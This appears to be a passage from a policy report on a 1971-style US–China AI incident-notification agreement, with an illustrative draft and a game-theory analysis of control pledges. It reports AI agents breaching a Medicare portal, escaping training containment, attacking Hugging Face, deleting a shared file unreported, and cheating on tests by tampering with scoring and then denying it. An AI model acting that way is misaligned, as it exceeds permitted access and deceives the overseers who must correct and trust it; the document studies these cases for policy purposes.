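The channel and the dialogue correspond to the 1971 agreement's procedural articles, on using the hotline and holding consultations. The earlier articles largely have no US–China counterpart. Neither government has promised to maintain and improve its safeguards, even with the 1971 qualifier "as it deems necessary". Their two safeguard pledges concern military decisions, but the models that have misbehaved in public, such as the one in the Medicare case, belonged to a company. Xi's call for human control would cover those models, but he and Trump have not made it a joint commitment.

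No published US–China undertaking obliges either side to warn the other, as Articles 2 and 3 of the 1971 agreement did. Article 3 might be the more useful model for AI because it puts the duty on the side that detects something unexplained. The victim of an intrusion may notice it before the government of the country where the model is running. There is also no counterpart to Article 4, which required advance notice of certain missile launches. Bessent hoped to exchange methods of testing models, but that would not commit either side to telling the other in advance about a test that might alarm it.

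The United States and China also have no common text. The 1971 agreement left many terms undefined, but Rogers and Gromyko signed the same text, which either government could later quote to the other. If a Chinese commander launched a large operation with no human involved, Washington could cite only what its own treasury secretary had said on television.

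## What a 1971-style agreement on AI would say

A few weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested that the United States and China sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 one. The two countries would tell each other about AI incidents over a hotline, as Washington and Moscow had promised to do for nuclear ones. They could also give notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, much as Article 4 required notice of some missile launches.

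In one of Ruhl's two examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Ruhl did not draft the clauses, and India's 2022 misfire showed how important they are.

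### Rival models

Other proposals start from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed in Moscow in May 1972. For years the two navies' ships had been shadowing, crowding and occasionally hitting each other. Under the agreement, a ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and pilots may not simulate attacks on them. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review how the rules were working, so officers could discuss specific incidents with their counterparts.

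An American government commission on AI proposed a version of this for autonomous systems. CNAS, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in a study of uncrewed vehicles (CNAS 2024). A fund managed by Ruhl paid for the study. Ruhl says that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a good model for rules on drones and ships, because each captain can see whether the other broke a rule. It is much less suited to an AI system in a data centre. The obvious rule of conduct for AI agents would be to stay out of the other country's computers, which neither country's intelligence services would welcome. But the 1972 agreement's annual meetings are worth copying, since the 1971 agreement provided for consultations only "as mutually agreed".

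At the ambitious end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Members would ban training runs above a set size, for example 10²⁴ calculations, and would approve and monitor smaller runs down to a second threshold, for example 10²². Inspectors would have physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

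A 1971-style agreement would do almost nothing about the danger Scher and colleagues describe. If a superintelligence escaped, Washington could promptly notify Beijing, but both governments might be unable to reverse the disaster. Scher and colleagues' plan, however, requires more inspection than the two countries have ever accepted from each other in any field. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, and that advances in AI would make the plan less effective.

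Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes one of the more modest proposals, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, and officials would meet to compare methods and learn how seriously the other side takes a problem. He thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also reject any bargain in which one side restrains itself only because the other does. Their model is the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions. They think the two governments negotiated only its timing and setting, because each already favoured the policy.

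Yet they would accept a commitment to contact the other side when something urgent happens between scheduled meetings. That is most of what Article 2 required, so they are closer to Ruhl than they might seem. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) also favour a narrow exchange on risks, citing the American scientists who shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing unauthorized nuclear use.

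Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, are the closest to a draft agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommends a voluntary line between civilian agencies for urgent technical warnings. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, adds a standing forum modelled on the American and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea. The two countries would use the forum to agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents.

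### An illustrative draft

The draft below is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It follows the order of the 1971 articles and departs from them where AI differs from nuclear weapons or where earlier agreements left an obvious gap.

| 1971 article | Illustrative AI version |
|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards | Each party maintains and improves, as it deems necessary, arrangements that allow the people responsible for advanced AI systems under its jurisdiction to direct, correct and stop them, and that guard against unauthorized use. |
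| 2. Notice of incidents | Each party notifies the other immediately when such a system acts outside its operators' control, or an unauthorized person uses it, and it enters or threatens computer systems in the other's territory or does something the other could mistake for an attack. The party whose company operates the system, or on whose territory it runs, makes every effort to stop it. |
| 3. Unidentified objects | A party that detects unexplained AI activity that could lead to a conflict between them notifies the other immediately. |
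| 4. Missile launches | Each party gives advance notice of tests and exercises in which autonomous systems could reach the other's networks, forces or territory. |
| 5. Other incidents | Each party avoids actions that the other could misread, and answers the other's requests for information. |
| 6. Channel | The parties use the AI incident channel, staff it around the clock and acknowledge every message. |
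| 7. Consultation | Officials meet every year to review incidents and update definitions. |
| 8 and 9. Duration and start | The agreement has no end date. It takes effect when each government can require its companies to report incidents. |

### What counts as a safeguard

As in 1971, a safeguard could be a rule for people or a technical device. OpenAI has published examples of both. In September 2026 its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety argument, and each should be able to veto the run. The nuclear two-person rule prevents anyone from acting alone, whereas this veto would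 let one manager stop a run that all the others supported.

The guidelines also recommend that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time. This resembles the weaklink in a warhead, which makes the weapon safe by failing early. OpenAI described further measures in November. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the company trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

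The 1971 agreement covered "existing" arrangements. The draft drops that word because a baseline of existing AI arrangements would be out of date within months. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its containment in August, found a gap in September and changed its methods again by November. The draft keeps "as it deems necessary". The phrase weakens the agreement, but without it each government could dispute how the other's laboratories work, and neither would be likely to sign.

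The annual meeting could compensate a little. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that states start with voluntary exchanges on their principles for human control. Knight and Singer sensibly suggest that officials could discuss tools that work outside a model, such as content filters, and how to organize safety tests, but not the model's inner workings or the specific tactics that make it misbehave. American officials similarly told Moscow that their weapons had coded locks but did not reveal the codes.

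The parties would also need to agree which systems are "advanced". According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), regulators in several countries are settling on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ training calculations. South Korea uses that figure as a reference point, and a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near it. The threshold would be good enough for a first version, but the annual meeting would have to revise it as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

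### Systems that companies own

In 1971 the words "under its control" referred fairly clearly to each government's own arsenal. In an AI agreement, they would cover military systems but leave out almost every model whose misbehavior made news in 2026. "Under its jurisdiction" would also cover companies' systems, but each government would then be making a promise about systems it does not run.

China could keep that promise more easily because its regulators already make developers register and test models, as Sheehan describes. The United States has no comparable system. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules. Nixon's administration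 could sign in 1971 without new legislation because bomber crews already took the president's orders. An administration that signed the AI version would probably need Congress to require companies to report incidents, so the draft delays its start.

Open models are harder still, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can download a copy and change it. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open. A developer in Hangzhou cannot switch off a copy running in Texas, so holding China responsible for stopping it would make little sense. Under the draft, the duty would fall on the United States, which could use Article 5 to ask China for the developer's technical help. If the copy were running in a third country under a local operator, neither party would have to stop it, but each would still have to share what it knew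 about a threat to the other.

### What replaces "possible detonation"

Officers usually know what a nuclear detonation is, even if they can't always tell whether one is likely, but AI has no single equivalent event. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands "an urgent large-scale response". This definition would exclude trivial cases, but it would also exclude a quiet intrusion into a government database, which could frighten the other side more than a large industrial accident that everyone understands.

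The draft therefore bases its test on what the other party would see, and India's 2022 misfire would have met it. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* gives a reason to use this test for AI, warning that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this uncertainty could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

This trigger would require officials to guess how the other side would interpret an event, and they would often guess in their own favour. A government could also use a notice as a false alibi, blaming a runaway AI after the other side catches its hackers. The recipient would not have to believe it, and other governments would stop trusting genuine warnings from a government that used the excuse often. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile incidents through other channels, but in the first hours nobody may know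 whether an incident is hostile.

Article 3 helps in some of these cases, but the side that detects an intrusion may hesitate to ask about it, since asking would reveal that it has noticed. Soviet and American officers had less reason to worry about this, because each side knew the other had radars and satellites to detect missiles.

### Stopping a system that can be in many places

In 1971 each party promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in an accident. A bomb is a single object, so the duty ends once specialists have disarmed it. To render an AI system harmless, a company would normally have to stop it running, cut off its network access, cancel any passwords it had obtained and look for copies elsewhere. If copies were running on the other party's servers, only that party could lawfully shut them down, which is one reason to notify it early.

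The company should also keep a record of what the system did, because if it deleted everything immediately, neither government could find out how far the incident had spread.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a misbehaving AI model may have influenced other models before anyone noticed, because developers use models to produce training data for other models and to grade their answers. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines say that a company should be able to trace all such uses to remove the effects. This work might take weeks, so the immediate duty in Article 2 could hardly cover it, but the parties could review it at their annual meeting.

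### Tests, the channel and the annual meeting

Ruhl's proposal for notice of large training runs is only weakly analogous to Article 4, although it looks like the natural successor. A missile test is visible from space and can look like an attack, whereas a training run is neither visible in that way nor aimed at anyone. Announcing a run could also tell a competitor when to expect a new model. Ruhl also pointed out that American companies already had to tell their own government about large runs under a 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

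Tests that could affect the other side are a better subject for advance notice. If a laboratory released thousands of AI agents onto the open internet, some might reach Chinese websites, and notice beforehand could prevent alarm. The European Leadership Network suggests similar notices for military exercises involving autonomous systems.

The draft requires round-the-clock staff for the channel and an acknowledgement of every message, because earlier US–China lines have failed in both respects. A call on the line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

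They suggest that the State Department should operate the American end of an AI channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical contact with the laboratories. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, its lead AI regulator. This would be sounder than a military line, which Beijing has tended to stop using when relations are bad.

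### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

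A US–China agreement would not have required notice, because the portal belonged to neither party. If Australia had been the other party, or the portal had been Chinese, Article 2 of the draft would have applied, because the agent had acted outside its operators' control and entered a government computer system. Even then, the threshold that Elmgren and Koh propose would probably not have required notice, since the breach did not endanger life or require a large-scale response.

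The notice would have had to come from the US government, so OpenAI would first have had to tell Washington. OpenAI could not have met a duty to report within days of the breach, because it did not know about it in June. If the company had been given 72 hours from discovery to report, and the government another day to pass the warning on, the other side would have heard by 16 August. The actual email arrived 25 days after that.

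OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The negotiators of the 1976 protocol solved a similar problem with prewritten messages. An AI version could be a short form stating which system was involved, which network it entered, whether it was still running and whether anyone had ordered the action, with details to follow.

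Who receives a warning matters as much as the deadline for sending it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email. A warning that took this long to reach anyone in authority would have been nearly useless to a foreign government waiting to learn whether it was under attack.

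Article 3 would not have helped, because the Australians apparently did not notice the intrusion. Only the party with the most reason to be embarrassed could have given notice, as with Soviet false alarms in the Cold War.

### The research model of September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes this as the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August. The company stopped the run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

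Under the draft, Washington would not have had to notify Beijing. The model was outside its operators' control, but OpenAI did not report that it had entered or threatened anything in China, and a few questions to a chatbot do not look like an attack. Washington could still have told Beijing voluntarily, to prevent rumours. However, Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend. If that happened and the exchange was in China, Washington would have had to notify Beijing.

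The incident reveals more about the duty to stop a system. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If the model had been attacking a Chinese network, Beijing could reasonably have asked whether this response counted as "every effort". OpenAI could have answered that it had installed an automatic shutdown and that its failure was not bad faith. That would be a good answer under Article 1 but a weaker one under Article 2, which concerns what people did after the alert.

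Like a failed launch attempt under the 1971 agreement, the September escape showed which safeguards worked and which did not, but created no duty to tell a rival. Chinese officials could still read about it because OpenAI published a technical report five days later, but American officials cannot count on a Chinese laboratory to do the same.

### What domestic rules could supply

A notification duty between countries depends on domestic reporting rules. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in 2027, sets a limit of about 72 hours, according to GCSP.

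The Medicare breach probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads files on a foreign government's server does not obviously fit. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. State officials may send reports to the federal government but do not have to, so even a reportable incident might never be reported to the federal government.

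Congress could fix both problems without creating a large new regulator. It could add intrusions into foreign systems to the list of reportable incidents and require companies to send a copy of the report to the federal office that runs the channel. The 72-hour limit would be reasonable for the full report, but if the agent is still active, the company should call within the hour.

China's domestic rules look faster. Its general regulations on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These reports go to the Cyberspace Administration, which might also help run the Chinese end of the channel, so Beijing could have the facts while Washington was still waiting for a company to report. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security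 incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The reporting rules seem to be aimed at damage to networks inside China, though, and it is unclear whether a laboratory in Shanghai would have to report that its model had broken into a computer in Ohio.

Elmgren and Koh admit that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. That is good advice for a voluntary channel. Rushing a binding duty to report is riskier, because a government could unknowingly break its promise if a company had not told it about an incident.

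## Whether self-interest would make an AI control pledge hold

The case for a self-judging pledge to keep AI under control depends on both governments wanting to do the work anyway.

### Why a ruler might keep the promise without inspectors

No ruler wants weapons or AI systems they can't control. A government that secretly breaks a disarmament treaty keeps weapons it may value highly, while one that secretly neglects to control its AI saves some money and time but is left with AI that may not do what it wants. If the savings are small, the government has little reason to cheat, and its rival can rely on the pledge without trusting the government or inspecting its systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made a similar argument in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, saying that the United States and China could address AI risks without broad trust.

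Moscow built its safeguards against peacetime launches to protect itself, without a request from Washington. Self-interest is a somewhat weaker reason to keep a pledge on AI, because a bomb that explodes by accident will probably explode where its owner keeps it, while an escaped AI agent can go anywhere it can reach over a network. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal did its damage in Australia, so the US government had less at stake than when a missile exploded in Arkansas.

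### Authoritarian governments and obedient instruments

A ruling party that governs through the army, the police and the censors could lose everything if they stopped obeying, whereas an elected government that loses control of one of its instruments may lose the next election. As officials hand more of that work to AI, a system that ignores orders, or takes them from someone else, becomes as dangerous to the party as a mutinous regiment. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, sees Xi's interest in maintaining order as a narrowing opening for cooperation with Washington.

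China has already written rules on losing control of AI, without any treaty requiring them. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a framework issued under the country's cyberspace regulator in 2024 warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

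However, the Communist Party's idea of control differs from AI controllability. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the Party worries most about its command over information, data and social order, and asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for human control. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk in September, the first was hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Chatbots also have to pass an ideological test before release, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. A model could pass that test and still break into a foreign computer.

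A government that badly wants control can also overestimate how much it has. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible. That might stop a system in a single Chinese data centre, but not copies running abroad. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans discuss. Yet in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment. Officials who answer to an authoritarian leader also have good reason to hide such failures, so the leader may learn of them late.

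Beijing's view of a risk can change, though. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, recalls that Chinese officials long resisted binding climate commitments because they thought these would slow growth, and that some commentators called global warming a Western conspiracy. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming affected China. Their report, published in 2006, found that it already threatened the country's food supply, and in 2011 the government made clean technology central to its five-year plan. Chan thinks that AI safety likewise has to become a Chinese priority rather than a foreign demand. If he is right, an investigation by Chinese officials into a Chinese incident would do more to support a control pledge than American warnings would.

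### An illustrative calculation

Suppose each of two governments faces a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would cost it 100. Control effort cuts the chance to 4 per cent, so the expected loss falls from 10 to 4, a gain of 6. The effort costs 3, leaving a net gain of 3. These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Control effort also takes time. A government that makes the effort while its rival does not will fall behind. If both make the effort, or neither does, the race between them stays as it was. The table shows what one government gains in each situation, compared with neither making the effort.

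| Competition | Both invest in control | It invests alone | Only its rival invests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: falling behind costs 1, getting ahead earns 1 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | Each invests anyway |
| Fear of falling behind: costs 5, getting ahead earns 2 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 2 | Each invests only if it expects the other to |
| Strong: falling behind costs 5, getting ahead earns 5 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 5 | Neither invests |

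When competition is weak, a government does better by investing, whether or not its rival does. If the rival invests, it gets 3 instead of 1, and if the rival does not, it gets 2 instead of 0. Both sides would keep a pledge to invest, but they would have invested without it.

When governments mainly fear falling behind, each one's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival invests, investing is worth 3 and skipping is worth 2. If the rival does not, investing loses 2 and skipping loses nothing. Both governments would be satisfied if both invested, but they can get stuck with neither investing. Investing makes sense only if a government thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to invest. At exactly two-thirds, both choices are worth 4/3 on average.

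A credible pledge could raise each side's confidence above that level. A government that expects its rival to believe its promise does best by keeping it, since 3 is more than 2. But a bare promise may not be credible. Even a government that intends to skip the effort would make the promise, because it gains 2 if its rival believes it and invests. Making the promise therefore gives neither side much reason to believe it.

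Under strong competition, a government does better by not investing in AI control, whatever its rival does. If the rival invests, not investing is worth 5 and investing is worth only 3. Both governments would prefer that both invest rather than neither, and both could sincerely sign a pledge to invest. But if neither can see what the other is doing, each has a reason to break the pledge.

The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own AI is. In the example, control effort removes 60 per cent of the risk. Even with no rival, the effort is worth its cost only if the government puts the initial chance of disaster above 5 per cent. A government that puts it at 2 per cent, perhaps because it expects to be able to shut the AI down, would gain 1.2 at a cost of 3, so it would not make the effort.

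Damage that crosses borders makes a pledge more desirable but no easier to keep. If a disaster in one country also caused damage of 50 in the other, each side's investment would be worth another 3 to its rival. Each government would then gain 6 if both invested. Under strong competition, each could still raise its gain to 8 by not investing while the other did.

### Which case fits AI

An AI control pledge would probably fall under all three cases, depending on what the governments promise to do. Keeping humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons is a case of weak competition, because each government favoured it anyway. Recording what an AI agent does and limiting the passwords it can use are also fairly cheap, and a developer loses little by doing them even if a rival does not.

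Some work on AI control also helps a company compete, since few customers would pay for an agent that deletes files other people are using and doesn't tell them. In a recent safety test, a developer's agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A short pause in training may not set a company back much either, since OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days in September without any promise from China.

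A country gives up much more by slowing down for months. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in the United States: America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This argument fits a government that fears falling behind, and it depends on the claim that China won't slow down. If a pledge could make that claim doubtful, the conclusion would no longer follow. But if competition is so strong that the United States would use a Chinese slowdown to pull further ahead, even a credible Chinese promise would not help.

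Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. After Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a worldwide effort to pace the most advanced AI, an analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Trump and Bessent insist on keeping the American lead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Qiushi essay that warned of a threat to human survival did not call for slower development, and that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would make a lead more valuable and push both governments to compete strongly for it.

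A pledge modelled on the 1971 agreement would therefore probably hold for the less burdensome controls. It might help with moderately burdensome ones, such as an extra month of testing before release, if each side had some evidence that the other was doing the same. It would be unlikely to survive a dispute over whether to delay a model expected to give one side a decisive advantage.

### How controllable current AI systems are

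By 1971 the two superpowers had years of experience with nuclear safeguards. AI developers have no safeguards as dependable. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the American security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, including by tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary they should respect. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest share of the 20 models tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

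In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Even 0.8 per cent is a lot for software that runs constantly, since a company that ran 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 800 cases of cheating a day. Most would be harmless, and cheating on a task is far less serious than escaping human control. But the figure does not rule out rarer and worse behaviour that a test with 25 scenarios would miss.

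The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar weakness when it tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted an action as cheating if the rules explicitly forbade it or if it went outside the task's limits. It used another AI model to look for cheating, and because that model may have missed some cases, AISI treats its results as minimum estimates. It also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports.

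Clear instructions reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more after being told not to, and some switched from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

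The best reply is that a pledge to maintain and improve safeguards requires effort but does not require the safeguards to be perfect. Nuclear safeguards were not perfect either, as the Goldsboro crash showed. AI models also differ widely in how much they cheat, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. In Kouremetis's experiment, a few sentences of instructions eliminated about three-quarters of the cheating.

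This reply works only if effort reduces the risk enough. If control methods cut the chance of disaster in the calculation from 10 per cent to 8 rather than to 4, a government would gain 2 but still give up 3. A self-interested government would then do nothing, even without a rival. Better methods would therefore make a pledge more reliable, so rivals have a reason to share some of them.

Americans could never test a Soviet warhead, but anyone can test most Chinese AI models because their developers publish them. Open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot did poorly in Gray Swan's cheating test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). American officials can therefore get some evidence about Chinese AI from a public website, but only about released models.

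### Developers who are not the government

A general who keeps a bomb safe works for the government that would suffer if it exploded, but a private developer would suffer only part of the damage from an AI disaster. If an American company expected to pay for a third of the damage, control effort worth 6 units to the country would be worth 2 to the company, and the company would save money by skipping that effort if it cost more than 2. Self-interest could so lead a government to promise control and a company in the same country to neglect it.

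Governments can close that gap by law, as China has begun to do, according to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026). The United States regulates private companies in many other dangerous industries and could do the same for AI. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. Anthropic, for example, told potential investors about the existential dangers of AI in its share prospectus.

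Still, rules have to address the right danger. Lee notes that Chinese developers usually worry most about violating rules on politically sensitive content, because that can ruin their business immediately. A developer under such pressure may spend its limited time on censorship and put off controlling an agent's internet access. American companies have no comparable censorship rules, but impatient investors may also lead them to put off this work.

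### Incidents that nobody recognizes

AI incidents can be hard to notice and even harder to trace, whereas most nuclear accidents are obvious to the people nearby. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have spent those five days wondering whether the US government was behind the attack.

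Ordinary monitoring may be enough to catch most of these incidents. The research organization METR collected cases of agents misbehaving, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. But none of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the developers had used it.

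That is encouraging, but a collection of known incidents cannot include the ones that agents hid successfully. Logs also help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach in its records. A government that wanted to keep its promise would have to make companies check such records continuously, which would cost money but slow the companies down very little.

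### Notices that reveal too much

Telling a rival about an incident can also reveal an AI system's abilities. If the United States notified Beijing that an American agent had broken into a well-protected Chinese network, Beijing would learn that the agent was good at breaking into networks, and possibly that the network had a weakness. The United States treats such abilities as strategic. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had earlier refused to let a Chinese think tank use one of them, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

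However, a short notice need not explain how the agent got in. The country under attack may already have discovered the break-in, and would then learn from the notice mainly that nobody ordered the attack. American companies also announce many of their models' abilities themselves. In April, Anthropic publicly described its Mythos model's ability to find unknown software flaws, before it gave the model to anyone outside a small group of partners.

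The objection is stronger for an incident entirely inside a laboratory. If an unreleased model showed an unexpected ability, a warning could start a race to copy it. Governments would probably keep quiet about such incidents, and a pledge that required them to report every one would invite cheating. The illustrative draft avoids this problem by requiring notice only when the other side could see or suffer the effects.

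### Pledges that give false comfort

A weak pledge may be worse than none if officials believe it has solved the problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that putting a human in front of a military AI system creates a false sense of security unless that person can exercise proper judgment. The presidents' understanding in Shenzhen could have this effect if generals treated a hurried approval as human control. A US senator might also vote against regulating AI companies, reasoning that Washington and Beijing had already agreed to keep AI under control.

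There is little evidence that the 1971 agreement had this effect. American officials delayed fixing dangerous weapons in the 1970s, but nobody has shown that they used the agreement as an excuse, and officials such as Harold Brown continued to worry about false alarms. A pledge is probably less misleading if negotiators state plainly in the text what it does not cover, but they rarely like to do that because it makes their achievement look smaller.

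Public tests would also limit false comfort, because neither government could easily claim that its companies' agents were under reliable control while an independent tracker showed them cheating on half their tasks.

### What could help without inspectors

The easiest remedy is to publish safeguards. Each government could describe the control rules it imposes on developers, and each company could publish its own procedures. In September, China released the third version of its AI safety framework in English as well as Chinese, and Thorbecke thinks Western readers were clearly the intended audience. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of whether models copy themselves and how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results.

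A company that publishes a false description of a safeguard risks exposure by its own employees, so its promise is a little more credible than a leader's statement at a summit. The description still does not prove that anyone uses the safeguard.

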